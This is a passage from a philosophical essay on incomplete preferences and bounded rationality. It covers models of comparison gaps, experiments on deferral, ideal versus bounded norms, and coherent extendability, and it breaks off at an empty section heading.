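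Put this way, the example mainly concerns what observers can find out, which is the third of Nau's situations and is compatible with complete preferences. But the accidents allow a stronger argument. If he would pick A when one rule of thumb comes to mind and B when another does, then "what he would choose" has several answers, and there is no reason to single out one of them as the preference he had all along. The same problem arises for reflective verdicts if they depend on the order in which someone thinks of the reasons, or if a consideration nobody has thought of yet could reverse them. Such a pair is awkward to classify because more thought will lead the agent to rank it, but there was no earlier preference for that thought to uncover. For these pairs, premise (2) seems true to me even on the more demanding meanings of "preference", though how many pairs are like this is an open question.

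### Options that are too complex to compare

Valenzuela-Stookey (2020), in *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty*, gives a precise model of gaps that come from limited understanding. The options are acts, meaning options whose payoff depends on which state of the world turns out to be actual. The model works in four steps:

1. An agent understands an act well if there is some sure payoff that it ranks as exactly equal to the act.
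2. Given certain axioms about these comparisons, there is a number N such that the agent understands an act well exactly when the act has at most N different payoffs (ignoring events with zero probability). The agent ranks these simple acts by expected utility.
3. The agent brackets a more complex act between two simple ones. The lower bound is the best simple act that never pays more than the complex act, and the upper bound is the worst simple act that never pays less.
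4. The agent ranks one act at least as high as another if it pays at least as much in every state, or if its lower bound is at least as good as the other's upper bound. If neither act meets this condition against the other, the pair is a gap.

Valenzuela-Stookey calls these Simple Bounds preferences. Suppose the translator has now read her contracts and found that her income depends on four equally likely states of the book market. The figures are in thousands of euros, and each thousand is worth one unit of utility. She can handle only two different payoffs (N = 2).

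| Act | Very weak market | Weak | Strong | Very strong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract A | 0 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Lower bound for A | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Upper bound for A | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Contract B | 46 | 36 | 16 | 6 | 26 |
| Lower bound for B | 36 | 36 | 6 | 6 | 21 |
| Upper bound for B | 46 | 46 | 16 | 16 | 31 |

She can tell that A is worth between 15 and 25 and B between 21 and 31. These ranges overlap, so her preferences have a gap. If she could handle three payoffs, the ranges would shrink to 17.5–22.5 for A and 23.5–28.5 for B, and she would prefer B. With four, she would value A at exactly 20 and B at exactly 26.

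If contract A came with a bonus of 1 in every state, she would immediately prefer the improved contract to A, because it pays more whatever happens, but its range of 16–26 would still overlap with B's. This is the same small-improvement pattern as in Raz's example of the two careers, and here it comes entirely from limited capacity.

If more thinking raises N, every gap in this model's preferences is a comparison the agent has not yet worked out. The agent has one utility function and one set of probabilities, and differs from an ordinary expected utility maximizer only in its limit on the number of payoffs. Valenzuela-Stookey motivates the limit with an agent that estimates an act's value from a finite sample, where acts with fewer payoffs lead to smaller errors. Sampling can also represent contemplation, in which the agent gradually consults a belief it already has. The model therefore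 describes agents for whom the forum reply is correct, but it assumes the underlying utility function and is not evidence that people have one.

An agent with such gaps may still have to choose, and Valenzuela-Stookey considers two ways of completing its preferences. A cautious agent values every act at its lower bound, and a reckless one values it at its upper bound. Offered a fixed salary of 18 instead of contract A, a cautious translator with N = 2 takes the salary, because the contract's lower bound is 15. A reckless one takes the contract, as she would if she fully understood it. If the salary is 22, the cautious translator correctly takes it, while the reckless one mistakenly takes the contract. Both have complete preferences, but neither understands the contract any better than before. The cautious translator would also be indifferent between contract A and a version that pays 41 in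 a very strong market, since the extra 1 doesn't change the lower bound.

### Sure judgments and forced choices

Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, keep judgments and choices apart by giving the agent two relations. The first, ≽, contains the comparisons that the agent finds easy and is sure about. The second, R, contains its choices from pairs, including the hard ones. Together they form a preference structure if they meet four conditions:

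1. ≽ is transitive and ranks every option level with itself, but it may have gaps.
2. R is complete, but it may violate transitivity.
3. R agrees with every easy comparison, whether that is a strict preference or a tie.
4. If x R y and y ≽ z, then x R z. The same holds if x ≽ y and y R z.

In Raz's example, the agent is sure that the better-paid legal career is better than the worse-paid one. If she would also choose the worse-paid one over the clarinettist's career, condition 4 requires her to rank the better-paid one at least as high as the clarinettist's, so she can't reject it for the clarinet. But when every comparison is hard, her choices may be circular. She might choose the better-paid legal career over the clarinet, the clarinet over diplomacy, and diplomacy over the better-paid legal career.

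To choose from a larger menu, she first drops every option that an easy comparison rules out, here the legal career without the raise. From the rest, she takes the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it in pairwise choices. The three remaining careers beat one another in a cycle, so she may choose any of them. If the menu also included accountancy, and she would choose each of the three over it, she would drop it.

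Nishimura and Ok prove that every preference structure corresponds to a set of transitive rankings. A comparison is easy when all the rankings agree on it, and x R y holds when at least one ranking puts x at least as high as y. Premise (2) can therefore be true of an agent's sure judgments and false of its choices. This helps a defender of completeness only modestly, because R covers every pair simply by recording what the agent does when it has to choose, and those choices may break transitivity. The model also does not specify whether more thought would make a hard comparison easy.

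Some comparisons are hard because the agent doesn't yet know what its options involve. In standard theory, an option is a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) object that real choices don't come with a list of states, and they instead treat options as descriptions written like small computer programs, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM; otherwise buy Google". If an agent's preferences between such programs satisfy certain axioms, one can construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities that represent them. If the preferences have gaps, the representation needs a set of probabilities or utility functions. Blume and colleagues suggest that several utility functions may reflect an agent who hasn't had time to think its tastes through. Two descriptions of the same option can also count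 as different options until the agent notices that they are equivalent. In a 1982 experiment that they discuss, 18% of people preferred radiation to surgery for lung cancer when they saw survival figures, but 44% did when they saw the same figures as deaths. The translator's two contracts might likewise grant identical terms in different words, and once she noticed this, she would rank them exactly equal.

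### Telling the two kinds of gap apart

Some designs for AI systems that people can shut down need lasting gaps in the agent's preferences, so a test for such gaps would be useful. The obvious test is to give the agent more time but no new facts. If it then ranks the pair, the gap was not lasting. If it doesn't, the gap may be lasting, or the agent may need a little more time. An agent under pressure may also close a gap by adopting something like the cautious rule, which lets it choose between the options without settling how they compare. New facts should be a separate test, since an agent that ranks the pair only after learning something may have lacked information rather than computation.

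Small improvements are more useful as evidence when we track how large they have to be as the agent keeps thinking. When the translator can handle two payoffs, a fixed salary has to reach 25 before she prefers it to contract A. With three payoffs it has to reach 22.5, and with four anything above 20 is enough. In the earlier table for Raz's careers, however, the lawyer's career has to improve by 5 units before both utility functions rank it at least as high as the clarinettist's. If those functions express the agent's settled values, further thought won't reduce this figure. So if the required improvement keeps shrinking as the agent thinks, that is a sign of an unresolved comparison. If it levels off, that is some evidence of a lasting gap in the agent's preferences, though the agent may just have stopped making progress.

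Simple Bounds preferences also suggest a test that uses chance. Suppose one option pays 20 in the two stronger markets, another pays 18 in the two weaker markets, and both pay nothing otherwise. With N = 2, the translator understands both and prefers the first, whose expected payoff is 10 rather than 9. Suppose a fair coin then decides whether she gets the option she picks or a third one, which pays 0, 20, 40 and 60 in the four markets. The first option now gives her expected payoffs of 0, 10, 30 and 40 in those markets, the second gives 9, 19, 20 and 30, and she can no longer rank them. This points to complexity as the cause, because an agent with a set of utility functions satisfies independence, so mixing the same third option into both choices never makes it unable to rank two options it could rank before.

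Experiments on people have mostly addressed the prior problem of telling gaps in preferences from ties. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argued that choices alone may be enough to do this. Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, tried to do it in the laboratory, and an earlier version, *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), describes the design in detail. The options were six pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20. The 282 participants each saw 50 menus of two, three or four options and could select as many as they liked from each. Half of them had to select at least one. The other half could also click "I'm not choosing now", which gave them no new information and cost them a little money if that menu later determined their reward.

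Gerasimou compared each person's choices with three models:

- Utility maximization: the person has complete preferences and selects every option that is at least as good as all the others.
- Undominated choice: the person has gaps and selects every option that isn't worse than another on the menu.
- Dominant choice: the person has gaps, selects an option only if it is at least as good as all the others, and otherwise defers.

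Under dominant choice, a person selects both options when they are tied and defers when there is a gap between them. Under undominated choice, she selects both in either case, so distinguishing a tie from a gap requires observing her choices from several menus. If she selects both X and Y from one menu, both Y and Z from another, but only X from a menu of X and Z, she can't be indifferent in both of the first two cases, so at least one of those pairs is a gap.

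One of the three models explained the choices of about 55% of participants well. Utility maximization fit best for 33% of participants, and one of the two models with gaps fit best for 22%. In the earlier version, where the percentages differ slightly, nearly two thirds of the people with gaps also showed the predicted differences between gaps and ties.

Participants who were free to defer deferred in 7.4% of their decisions, and about half deferred at least once. They deferred on about 12% of the menus with two options but only 4% of those with four. People with a clear favourite but gaps in their preferences among the other options would be expected to show this pattern, since a favourite appears in a third of the pairs and two thirds of the menus of four. However, the button for deferring was at the bottom of the list, and participants often had to scroll to reach it.

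Participants who could defer also chose more consistently. Leaving deferrals aside, 13% of them made choices that fitted utility maximization perfectly, compared with 4% of those who couldn't defer. Some difference would be expected because deferring removes choices that might have been inconsistent, but the group that could defer also did better when compared with simulated random choices at the same menus. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues had found a similar effect in *Choice, Deferral and Consistency* (2022), where participants could select only one option at a time. They suggest that such experiments can help distinguish irrational behaviour from behaviour that is hesitant or "not-yet-rational".

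Neither experiment establishes that these gaps are comparisons the participants had not yet worked out. Gerasimou's participants took between 6 and 13 seconds on average to defer, depending on the size of the menu, and nobody asked them to go through the same menus again after thinking for longer. The slower participants were less consistent, perhaps because people with clear preferences decide quickly. The number of comparisons can't explain why some participants left gaps, because six options make only 15 pairs, which anyone can go through in a few minutes.

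## Whether a standard that no finite agent can meet still binds it

According to premise (3), rationality does not require what an agent cannot do or what takes more effort than it is worth. Much of the philosophical work on the claim about inability concerns beliefs rather than preferences.

The usual example of such a standard is logical omniscience. By the axioms of probability, every logical truth has probability 1. So if a rational person's degrees of belief, or credences, must obey those axioms, she must be certain of every logical truth, however complicated. No human can do this. *Settling the Unsettled* describes a mathematical theorem that nobody has proved yet, to which most people would understandably assign a credence of 0.5. It seems harsh to call them irrational. Completeness raises the same problem for preferences, at least if the ranking has to be accurate. Carr's *Why Ideal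 Epistemology?* lists complete and transitive preferences as practical counterparts of these demanding norms for belief.

### Ideals that apply to everyone

Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, argues that rationality really does require logical omniscience. The argument he has to answer runs roughly as follows:

- (a) If rationality requires me to be logically omniscient, then I ought to be.
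- (b) If I ought to be, then I can be.
- (c) I can't be.
- (d) So rationality doesn't require it.

Smithies points to people who are plainly irrational and can't help it. A patient with Capgras delusion, for example, believes that an impostor has replaced her husband. She can't believe otherwise, but her belief is still irrational. If one person's inability doesn't free her from a requirement, it is unclear why an inability that everyone shares should do so. Smithies also quotes the philosopher David Christensen, who wrote in 2004 that "we need not grade on effort". We already judge chess players and scientists by standards whose upper end no human reaches.

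Smithies thinks the argument equivocates between two senses of "ought". In a thin sense, you ought to do whatever a standard requires, whether or not you can. Richard Feldman's example is that jugglers ought to keep their balls in the air. In a thick sense, you ought to do only what others could fairly blame you for not doing. Step (b) is false in the thin sense and step (a) is false in the thick sense, so neither sense makes both steps true.

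This is a good answer to the argument from inability, but we still need a reason to think that the standard is correct. Scientists use idealizations without concluding that the world ought to match them. For example, a common model in ecology treats the size of an animal population as a continuous quantity, although animals come in whole numbers. Completeness might be a harmless idealization of this kind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's remark about mathematical convenience suggests.

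Christensen offers a positive reason to treat logical omniscience as an ideal, which Smithies takes up. Kelly has noticed a grizzly bear cub close by and knows that being near one is dangerous, but she never concludes that she is in danger. Cherry also knows that anyone near a cub is in danger, but doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. Someone who got rid of every mistake like Kelly's would be logically omniscient, though she could still be ignorant of many facts about bears. This also answers Richard Foley's objection that if knowing all of logic were an ideal of rationality, knowing every fact would have to be one as well.

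Christensen's reason applies to only some preference gaps. The translator has read her two contracts but can handle only two different payoffs. Her utilities and probabilities already imply that contract B is better, but she hasn't worked it out, so she is in Kelly's position. The would-be clarinettist may not be, because he might have drawn every possible inference about law and music and still have no rate at which to exchange salary for music. Removing mistakes like Kelly's would settle every comparison like the translator's but might leave his gap open. So this defence of ideals supports an ideal of resolving whatever more thought would resolve, which is weaker than completeness.

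### Norms fitted to the agent's means

On the opposing view, a norm binds an agent only if the agent could follow it. In *Epistemological strata and the rules of right reason*, Cummins, Poirier and Roth (2004) say that the principle that capacities constrain normative assessment is a cornerstone of naturalistic epistemology, which uses the sciences to study knowledge.

The best argument for this view is that ideal norms can be terrible advice. Christensen himself gives an example in which he has proved a fairly complex theorem of logic, checked the proof several times, and considers whether to bet his house against a nickel that the proof is correct. An ideal reasoner would be certain of the proof and accept the bet. A human being who makes mistakes and regularly accepted such bets would eventually lose their house. Similarly, someone who tried to rank all 2⁵⁰ possible houses accurately before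 buying one would never buy a house. Even if she could rank them all, she would fill her memory with comparisons she would never use.

Smithies agrees that by ordinary standards, which allow for human limits, Christensen should refuse the bet. He derives those standards by ranking the options by the ideal standard, striking out those that the agent can't take on the basis of good enough reasoning, and requiring the best option left.

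Carr reaches a similar position through linguistics. On the standard account of the word, what someone "ought" to do depends on a ranking of possibilities from better to worse and on which circumstances we hold fixed. Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, and they rely on the same library rules. Ideal norms likewise apply to actual humans, even though we fail to satisfy them. Further norms apply to people who have already failed, as the rule about fines applies to people with overdue books.

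If this is right, premise (3) is true only when we hold the agent's limits fixed. The argument against completeness can still succeed, but its conclusion is then about what rationality requires of an agent given its limits. A defender of ideal norms can accept that conclusion and add that the agent still falls short of an ideal.

Some writers would drop the ideal altogether. Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, distinguishes two views of bounded rationality. In the older one, maximizing expected utility is the right way to choose, and taking the first option that is good enough is a shortcut for people who are short of time. In the newer one, there may be no right way to choose that the shortcut falls short of. Millgram argues that almost nobody meets the conditions for having a utility function, so "maximize your expected utility" is undefined for actual people, not just too slow to carry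 out.

People may not have complete preferences, but that doesn't settle whether they ought to. Completeness is one of the conditions for having a utility function of the usual kind. A defender of completeness will say that anyone who doesn't meet the condition has already gone wrong, and pointing out that nearly everyone fails to meet it doesn't answer this objection.

### Approaching an ideal by degrees

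An unreachable ideal could still guide an agent if getting closer to it were always an improvement. Julia Staffel has developed this idea for credences. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, explains that the standard theory distinguishes only between coherent credences, which obey the probability axioms perfectly, and incoherent ones. It puts every human being in the second group, no matter how incoherent their credences are. She therefore measures degrees of incoherence. Staffel (2019), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, argues that with a suitable measure, reducing incoherence improves accuracy however the world turns out.

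Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't, though the two should add up to 1. We can measure his inaccuracy by adding the squared distance of each credence from the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false). He will also pay up to 60 cents for a bet that returns €1 if it rains, and the same for a bet that returns €1 if it doesn't. If he buys both at that price, he pays €1.20 and gets back €1 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

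| Credence in rain / no rain | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it stays dry | Sure loss on the two bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 | €0.20 |
| 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.505 | €0.10 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 | none |

Lowering both credences equally makes him more accurate in either kind of weather, and even a partial move helps. But the last row is perfectly coherent as well, and it leaves him less accurate than before if the day stays dry. So the direction matters. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, describes Staffel's result in just this way: there is *some* way of nudging incoherent credences toward coherence that is guaranteed to help. (He also thinks that her strategy needs a small change.)

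A preference gap has no obvious equivalent. The conflict between the forecaster's two numbers shows that their sum is too high, but an unranked pair gives no such indication. We could measure distance from completeness by counting gaps, but then an agent could get halfway to the ideal by tossing a coin to rank half of its unranked pairs.

An example from Smithies shows why a finite agent should approximate an ideal reasoner's reasoning rather than its credences. You are given a list of 50 theorems and 50 "anti-theorems", all so complicated that you can do no better than chance at telling them apart. An ideal reasoner would be certain of every theorem and give the anti-theorems no credence. If you guessed, you might by luck come close to those credences, but it is more reasonable to have a credence of 0.5 in each statement, because a guess doesn't approximate the ideal reasoner's reasoning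 however well it turns out.

Distance from the ideal is even harder to measure when the ideal has several parts. Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, describes a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles, but drifts towards the Xi'an noodles when the menu also includes Lanzhou noodles, which he likes less. Two models can explain this with identical mathematics. In one, the diner has a stable ranking and consults it through noisy samples, so his choices sometimes depart from his preferences. In the other, his preferences are his tendencies to draw those samples, so his choices always reflect his preferences, but those preferences no longer form a stable ranking. Aronowitz thinks that any exact weighting of these two sorts of consistency, to decide which diner is closer to being fully rational, would be quite arbitrary. The same goes for comparing an agent that has ten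 gaps in its preferences and no cycles with one that has no gaps and a single cycle.

### Paying to act on an invented preference

A more serious difficulty is what economists call the problem of the second best. When one condition for the best outcome can't be met, getting closer to the best in other respects can make things worse. Smithies discusses Gary Watson's example of a squash player who is so angry after a humiliating defeat that he may hit his opponent with his racquet. Ideally he would walk over, shake hands and say thank you. Given his temper, he had better leave the court at once. Walking over would bring him closer to the ideal, but he might then hit his opponent instead of shaking hands.

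The translator can get into similar trouble by filling a gap. With a capacity of two payoffs, she knows only that contract A is worth between €15,000 and €25,000 and contract B between €21,000 and €31,000. A is actually worth €20,000 and B €26,000. Suppose she has signed one contract and can switch to the other for a fee of €1,000.

If she leaves the gap alone, she has no preference to justify paying the fee, so we can suppose she keeps what she has. If she instead decides she ought to have complete preferences, suppose she tosses a coin and values the winning contract at 24 and the losing one at 22. Both numbers fit everything she knows about either contract. If the coin favours the contract she doesn't have, she will pay to switch, because 24 − 1 is more than 22.

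| Contract she has signed | Leaves the gap | Coin favours her contract | Coin favours the other | Average with the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 25 | 22.5 |
| B | 26 | 26 | 19 | 22.5 |
| Average | 23 | 23 | 22 | 22.5 |

At worst, she pays 1 to exchange a contract worth 26 for one worth 20. She may instead gain from the exchange. But if she is equally likely to have signed either contract, the invented preference costs her 0.5 on average, because she pays the fee half the time and learns nothing about the contracts by doing so.

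She could avoid the fee by declaring the contracts exactly equal, since she won't pay to exchange one thing for its equal. But if she treats every unranked pair as a tie, contract B will tie with contract A both with and without A's bonus of 1. Since she prefers A with the bonus, her preferences will be complete but no longer transitive.

A defender of completeness would tell her to use her best estimate instead. The midpoints of the two ranges are 20 and 26, so she would choose B, and she would be right. Filling gaps, then, isn't always a mistake. But the estimate helps her because the ranges contain information about the contracts, whereas the coin made her preferences just as complete without helping her.

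Carr goes further, arguing that a bounded reasoner can be subject to *stricter* norms than an ideal one. Her example is an imaginary mathematician who goes straight from the basic axioms of arithmetic to Lagrange's four-square theorem (every natural number is the sum of four square numbers). The inference is valid, so an ideal reasoner may make it, but we would call it irrational in a human because it looks like a lucky guess. Carr explains this by convention. People need to agree on a manageable set of rules to trust one another's conclusions, and this inference is not in the set. If something similar is true of preferences, then an agent that confidently ranks a pair it hasn't worked out may be breaking a rule, and rationality may require it to leave the pair unranked.

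### Whether the same excuse covers cycles

Premise (3) may prove too much. People also have inconsistent beliefs and cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No finite agent with enough opinions can be sure of avoiding either. If limits excuse gaps in preferences, perhaps they excuse these failures as well, and then few requirements of rationality would remain.

Carr gives some reason to think that no natural line separates the limits that excuse us from those that make us irrational. We usually treat slow processing and poor memory as excuses, but delusions, unreliable rules of thumb and an inflated view of one's own driving as forms of irrationality. We can't pick out the excuses as the limits that all humans share, because many of the forms of irrationality are just as widespread. We also can't pick out the forms of irrationality as the things we can improve, because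 people can train their memories too. Carr concludes that the line is blurry, and that convention or context determines where we draw it.

The most promising reply is that gaps and cycles are different kinds of failure. In a gap, the agent hasn't formed a preference, whereas a cycle is a conflict among preferences it has formed. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, notes a related difference. Someone who believes that p, and that if p then q, but doesn't believe that q, can fix this by giving up one of her two beliefs. But she can close a gap in her preferences only by forming a new attitude.

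A bounded agent can give up a preference with almost no computation, but forming an accurate one may take more than it has. If its preferences among three options form a cycle, it can remove the cycle by withdrawing two of them. Withdrawing only one isn't enough, because the remaining two would imply a ranking of the third pair by transitivity. This repair leaves two pairs unranked, so the agent can use it only if preferences are allowed to be incomplete.

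The translator example also shows that limits can leave gaps in an agent's preferences without producing cycles. The comparisons the translator makes are transitive whether she can handle two payoffs or three.

But an agent has to find a conflict before it can repair it, and that also takes computation. If the agent keeps a plain list of its strict preferences, a standard search finds any cycle in a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of options plus the number of preferences. With a million options and ten million preferences, that is about eleven million steps, which is trivial for a computer. The search can become impractical if the agent stores its preferences in a more compact form, such as a CP-net. Goldsmith and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a CP-net is consistent is PSPACE-complete when the dependences between features may run in a circle. An agent with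 a large network of this sort may have a cycle in its preferences that it has no practical way of finding.

So the objection is partly right, and anyone who accepts premise (3) should admit that limits excuse some hidden conflicts too. I don't think this admission is very damaging, because the excuse lasts only until the agent notices the conflict, which it can then fix by withdrawing preferences. Noticing a gap, however, doesn't make the agent any better able to close it.

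Agents can also prevent cycles easily by choosing a suitable way to store their preferences. For instance, a CP-net never implies a cyclic preference if its dependences don't run in a circle. Agents can prevent gaps just as easily, by using a checklist or adding up points. But a rule that prevents gaps, unlike one that only prevents cycles, has to rank every pair, including those on which the agent has no view and no evidence.

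But the distinction between omissions and conflicts doesn't excuse every gap. Kelly's failure to realize that she was in danger was an omission, and we blame her for it. If the woman who ranks oatmeal above cereal, and cereal level with toast, failed to conclude that oatmeal beats toast, she would have a gap that she could close in a second. It would be odd to excuse her just because she hadn't contradicted herself. The excuse depends on how hard the gap is to close, and premise (3) needs to be read with that in mind.

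### Binding only ideal agents, or no agent

The conclusion that completeness binds only ideal agents is easily confused with the conclusion that it binds no agent.

Limits on computation exempt at most bounded agents from completeness. They don't exempt an ideal agent, which has no such limits, but they don't show that completeness binds it either. Anyone who thinks it does needs a separate argument. Christensen's point about good reasoning won't be enough, since it applies only to gaps in preferences that better reasoning would close.

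The difference matters in practice for an agent whose abilities improve. If its limits are only an excuse, they excuse less as its capacity grows. Once the translator can handle four payoffs, she can see that B is worth more and has no excuse for not ranking the two contracts. If completeness binds no agent, the clarinettist can think as long as he likes, with any help he likes, and still be rational without ranking his two careers.

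An argument for this more radical position has to be about lasting gaps, and Lederman provides one. Mira loves marbles and matchsticks for quite different reasons. Suppose that trading two matchsticks for four marbles would be neither better nor worse for her than keeping what she has, nor exactly as good. Suppose also that she knows this and every other fact about what is better than what, and that nothing else is at stake. If someone told her that she was rationally required to have a preference or be indifferent, she could reasonably refuse, however fast she can think, because she knows that none of these attitudes would match the facts. Lederman concludes that if betterness has gaps, rationality is unlikely to require complete preferences.

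It depends on whether betterness has gaps, and some philosophers deny that there are any. Lederman describes a puzzle that gives them some support. We offer Mira a coin toss. On heads, she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles. On tails, she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. She doesn't prefer either result to what she has now. But on average the gamble gives her one extra marble and one extra matchstick, which she would gladly take as a gift. She values each additional marble and matchstick as much as the last, and neither likes nor dislikes risk as such. The puzzle is what she should think of the gamble.

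Given how she values gambles on marbles alone and on matchsticks alone, the independence axiom requires her to prefer the coin toss. But it seems bizarre to prefer a gamble to what you have when you don't prefer any of its prizes. This can't happen with a single utility function, because the gamble's utility is an average of its prizes' utilities and can't be higher than all of them. People who allow gaps in preferences therefore have to give up one of these plausible principles, while those who insist on completeness can keep them all.

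Lederman thinks the puzzle is some evidence, but not strong evidence, that rationality requires completeness. Betterness among outcomes, such as lives or collections of marbles, may be a different relation from betterness among gambles, so we may learn little from the trouble with gambles about whether outcomes have a complete ranking.

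## Requiring preferences that could be completed instead of complete ones

Decision theorists who give up completeness usually require instead that an agent's preferences be coherently extendable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). This means that the agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without violating transitivity or any other rule of rationality.

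### From Jeffrey to Bradley

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the idea to work that Richard Jeffrey published in 1983. Jeffrey thought that a theory of probabilities and utilities need not assume that people have exact values for everything. It can describe a person by all the probability and utility functions that agree with the judgements she has made. Mark Kaplan argued in the same period that a person's evidence is often too thin to justify ranking two options, and that she is guilty of false precision if she ranks them anyway.

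Bradley (2015) reports in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* that James Joyce, in a 1999 book, does not require complete preferences because he counts completeness as a structural axiom. Such an axiom helps to prove a theorem but does not express a requirement of rationality. Transitivity restricts which judgements an agent can combine, whereas completeness requires the agent to have a judgement about every pair of options. Bradley agrees with Joyce that rationality doesn't require this.

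Richard Bradley ties the idea most closely to limited computation. He thinks standard theory is essentially correct for agents who have reached a view on everything relevant and thought through all the implications. Real agents lack the time and computing power for that, and he considers it undesirable as well as impossible for them to form attitudes to every contingency. He wants "a normative theory of rationality for the bounded", and he handles gaps in preferences by requiring that the preferences be coherently extendable. In the published version of his book (2017), in *Imprecise Bayesianism*, Bradley adds that he is describing full rationality for bounded agents, not a lesser kind of rationality.

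Of these reasons for excusing incomplete preferences, only lack of time is limited to bounded agents. Thin evidence can leave gaps in an ideal agent's preferences too, and Joyce's point about axioms applies to any agent.

### Extending a plain ranking

Nishimura and Ok (2024), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, define a completion as a complete and transitive ranking that preserves all the agent's strict preferences and ties. Without the requirement to preserve strict preferences, a ranking that ties all options would complete any preferences, including cyclic ones.

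In 1930 the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved that every partial order, meaning a transitive ranking that may have gaps but has no ties, can be extended to a complete one. For a finite list of options the proof is a procedure, which also works if there are ties:

1. Pick an unranked pair, x and y, and put x above y.
2. Put every option that ranks at least as high as x above every option that ranks no higher than y.
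3. Repeat until no unranked pairs are left.

Step 2 could cause a conflict only if the agent already had b ≽ a for some a and b with a ≽ x and y ≽ b. But then y ≽ b ≽ a ≽ x, so by transitivity the agent would already have ranked y at least as high as x, and the pair would not have been a gap. With infinitely many options, the general proof relies on the axiom of choice, so it shows that a completion exists without giving a way to compute one.

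The woman choosing breakfast ranks oatmeal above cereal and cereal level with toast, and has no view on how kedgeree compares with any of them. Suppose she hasn't noticed that oatmeal therefore ranks above toast. Every completion still ranks oatmeal above toast, because completions must be transitive. Her preferences therefore have exactly five completions, with kedgeree above oatmeal, level with it, between oatmeal and the other two, level with those two, or last.

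Now suppose she also says that she prefers kedgeree to oatmeal and toast to kedgeree:

kedgeree ≻ oatmeal ≻ cereal ∼ toast ≻ kedgeree

Any transitive ranking that agrees with the first three judgements puts kedgeree above toast, but the last judgement puts toast above kedgeree, so no completion exists. She hasn't compared oatmeal with toast or cereal with kedgeree, but filling those gaps can't help, because adding preferences never removes a conflict between the ones she has. In general, a cycle that contains at least one strict preference rules out every completion, and the economist Kotaro Suzumura showed in 1976 that preferences without such a cycle can always be completed.

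She can make her preferences extendable again by withdrawing any one of the four judgements, without having to draw the conclusions that follow from the other three. In this respect, extendability is weaker than transitivity. *Abstract rationality* separates three logical conditions on attitudes: consistency, completeness and closedness. If closedness means, roughly, that an agent accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts, then extendability belongs with consistency. It rules out conflicts, but a woman who hasn't noticed that oatmeal beats toast can still satisfy it.

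### Extending preferences over lotteries

When the options are lotteries, a completion also has to satisfy the other axioms of expected utility. Nau shows how to turn this into a question about inequalities. If a lottery P gives outcome i the probability pᵢ and a lottery Q gives it qᵢ, then weakly preferring P to Q means

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · uᵢ ≥ 0

The probabilities are known and the utilities uᵢ are unknown, so each stated preference is a linear inequality in the uᵢ, with ≥ for a weak preference and > for a strict one. The utility functions that satisfy a finite list of weak preferences form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents.

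The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, in ascending order of preference. We can set the utility of Amsterdam to 0 and that of Cardiff to 1, which leaves one unknown, the utility b of Bangkok. Suppose the traveller makes the following statements, where every lottery that doesn't give her the better holiday gives her Amsterdam:

| Stated preference | Inequality | What it implies |
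|---|---|---|
| Bangkok over a 50% chance of Cardiff | b > 0.5 | b is above 0.5 |
| A 75% chance of Cardiff over Bangkok | 0.75 > b | b is below 0.75 |
| A 50% chance of Bangkok over a 40% chance of Cardiff | 0.5b > 0.4 | b is above 0.8 |

The first two statements are coherently extendable, because any b between 0.5 and 0.75 satisfies both. They leave open how Bangkok compares with a 60% chance of Cardiff, since Bangkok ranks higher for some of these values of b and the lottery ranks higher for others. The three statements together are not coherently extendable.

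Her preferences contain no cycle, however, so Szpilrajn's procedure could complete them as a plain ranking. The conflict comes from independence. She prefers a 75% chance of Cardiff to the certainty of Bangkok, so by independence she should still prefer Cardiff when both chances are halved, to 37.5% and 50%. But she also prefers that 50% chance of Bangkok to a 40% chance of Cardiff. By transitivity, she then prefers a 37.5% chance of Cardiff, her favourite holiday, to a 40% chance of it. Whether preferences are extendable therefore depends on which other rules the completion must obey.

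Things get more complicated when the agent also has to supply her own probabilities. Nau discusses an example by the statisticians Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane with two possible states of the world and three prizes, the worst with utility 0 and the best with utility 1. In our version, the agent has two advisers. One gives the first state a probability of 0.1 and the middle prize a utility of 0.1, while the other gives them 0.3 and 0.4. The agent prefers one gamble to another when both advisers give it a higher expected utility. She then adds that the middle prize is strictly better than a 10% chance of the best prize and strictly worse than a 40% chance.

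Neither adviser's figures fit this addition, because each adviser regards the middle prize as exactly equal to one of those two chances. Averaging the advisers' expected utilities satisfies everything she has said, but it makes the utility of the middle prize depend on the state. With equal weights, that utility is about 0.33 in the first state and 0.23 in the second. So no single pair of a probability function and a utility function agrees with her preferences, even though they satisfy all the axioms that Seidenfeld and colleagues impose. Preferences can therefore obey every rule except completeness and still have no completion of the standard kind. Nau's axioms, which include a stronger continuity condition, guarantee that such a completion exists.

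### What it costs to check

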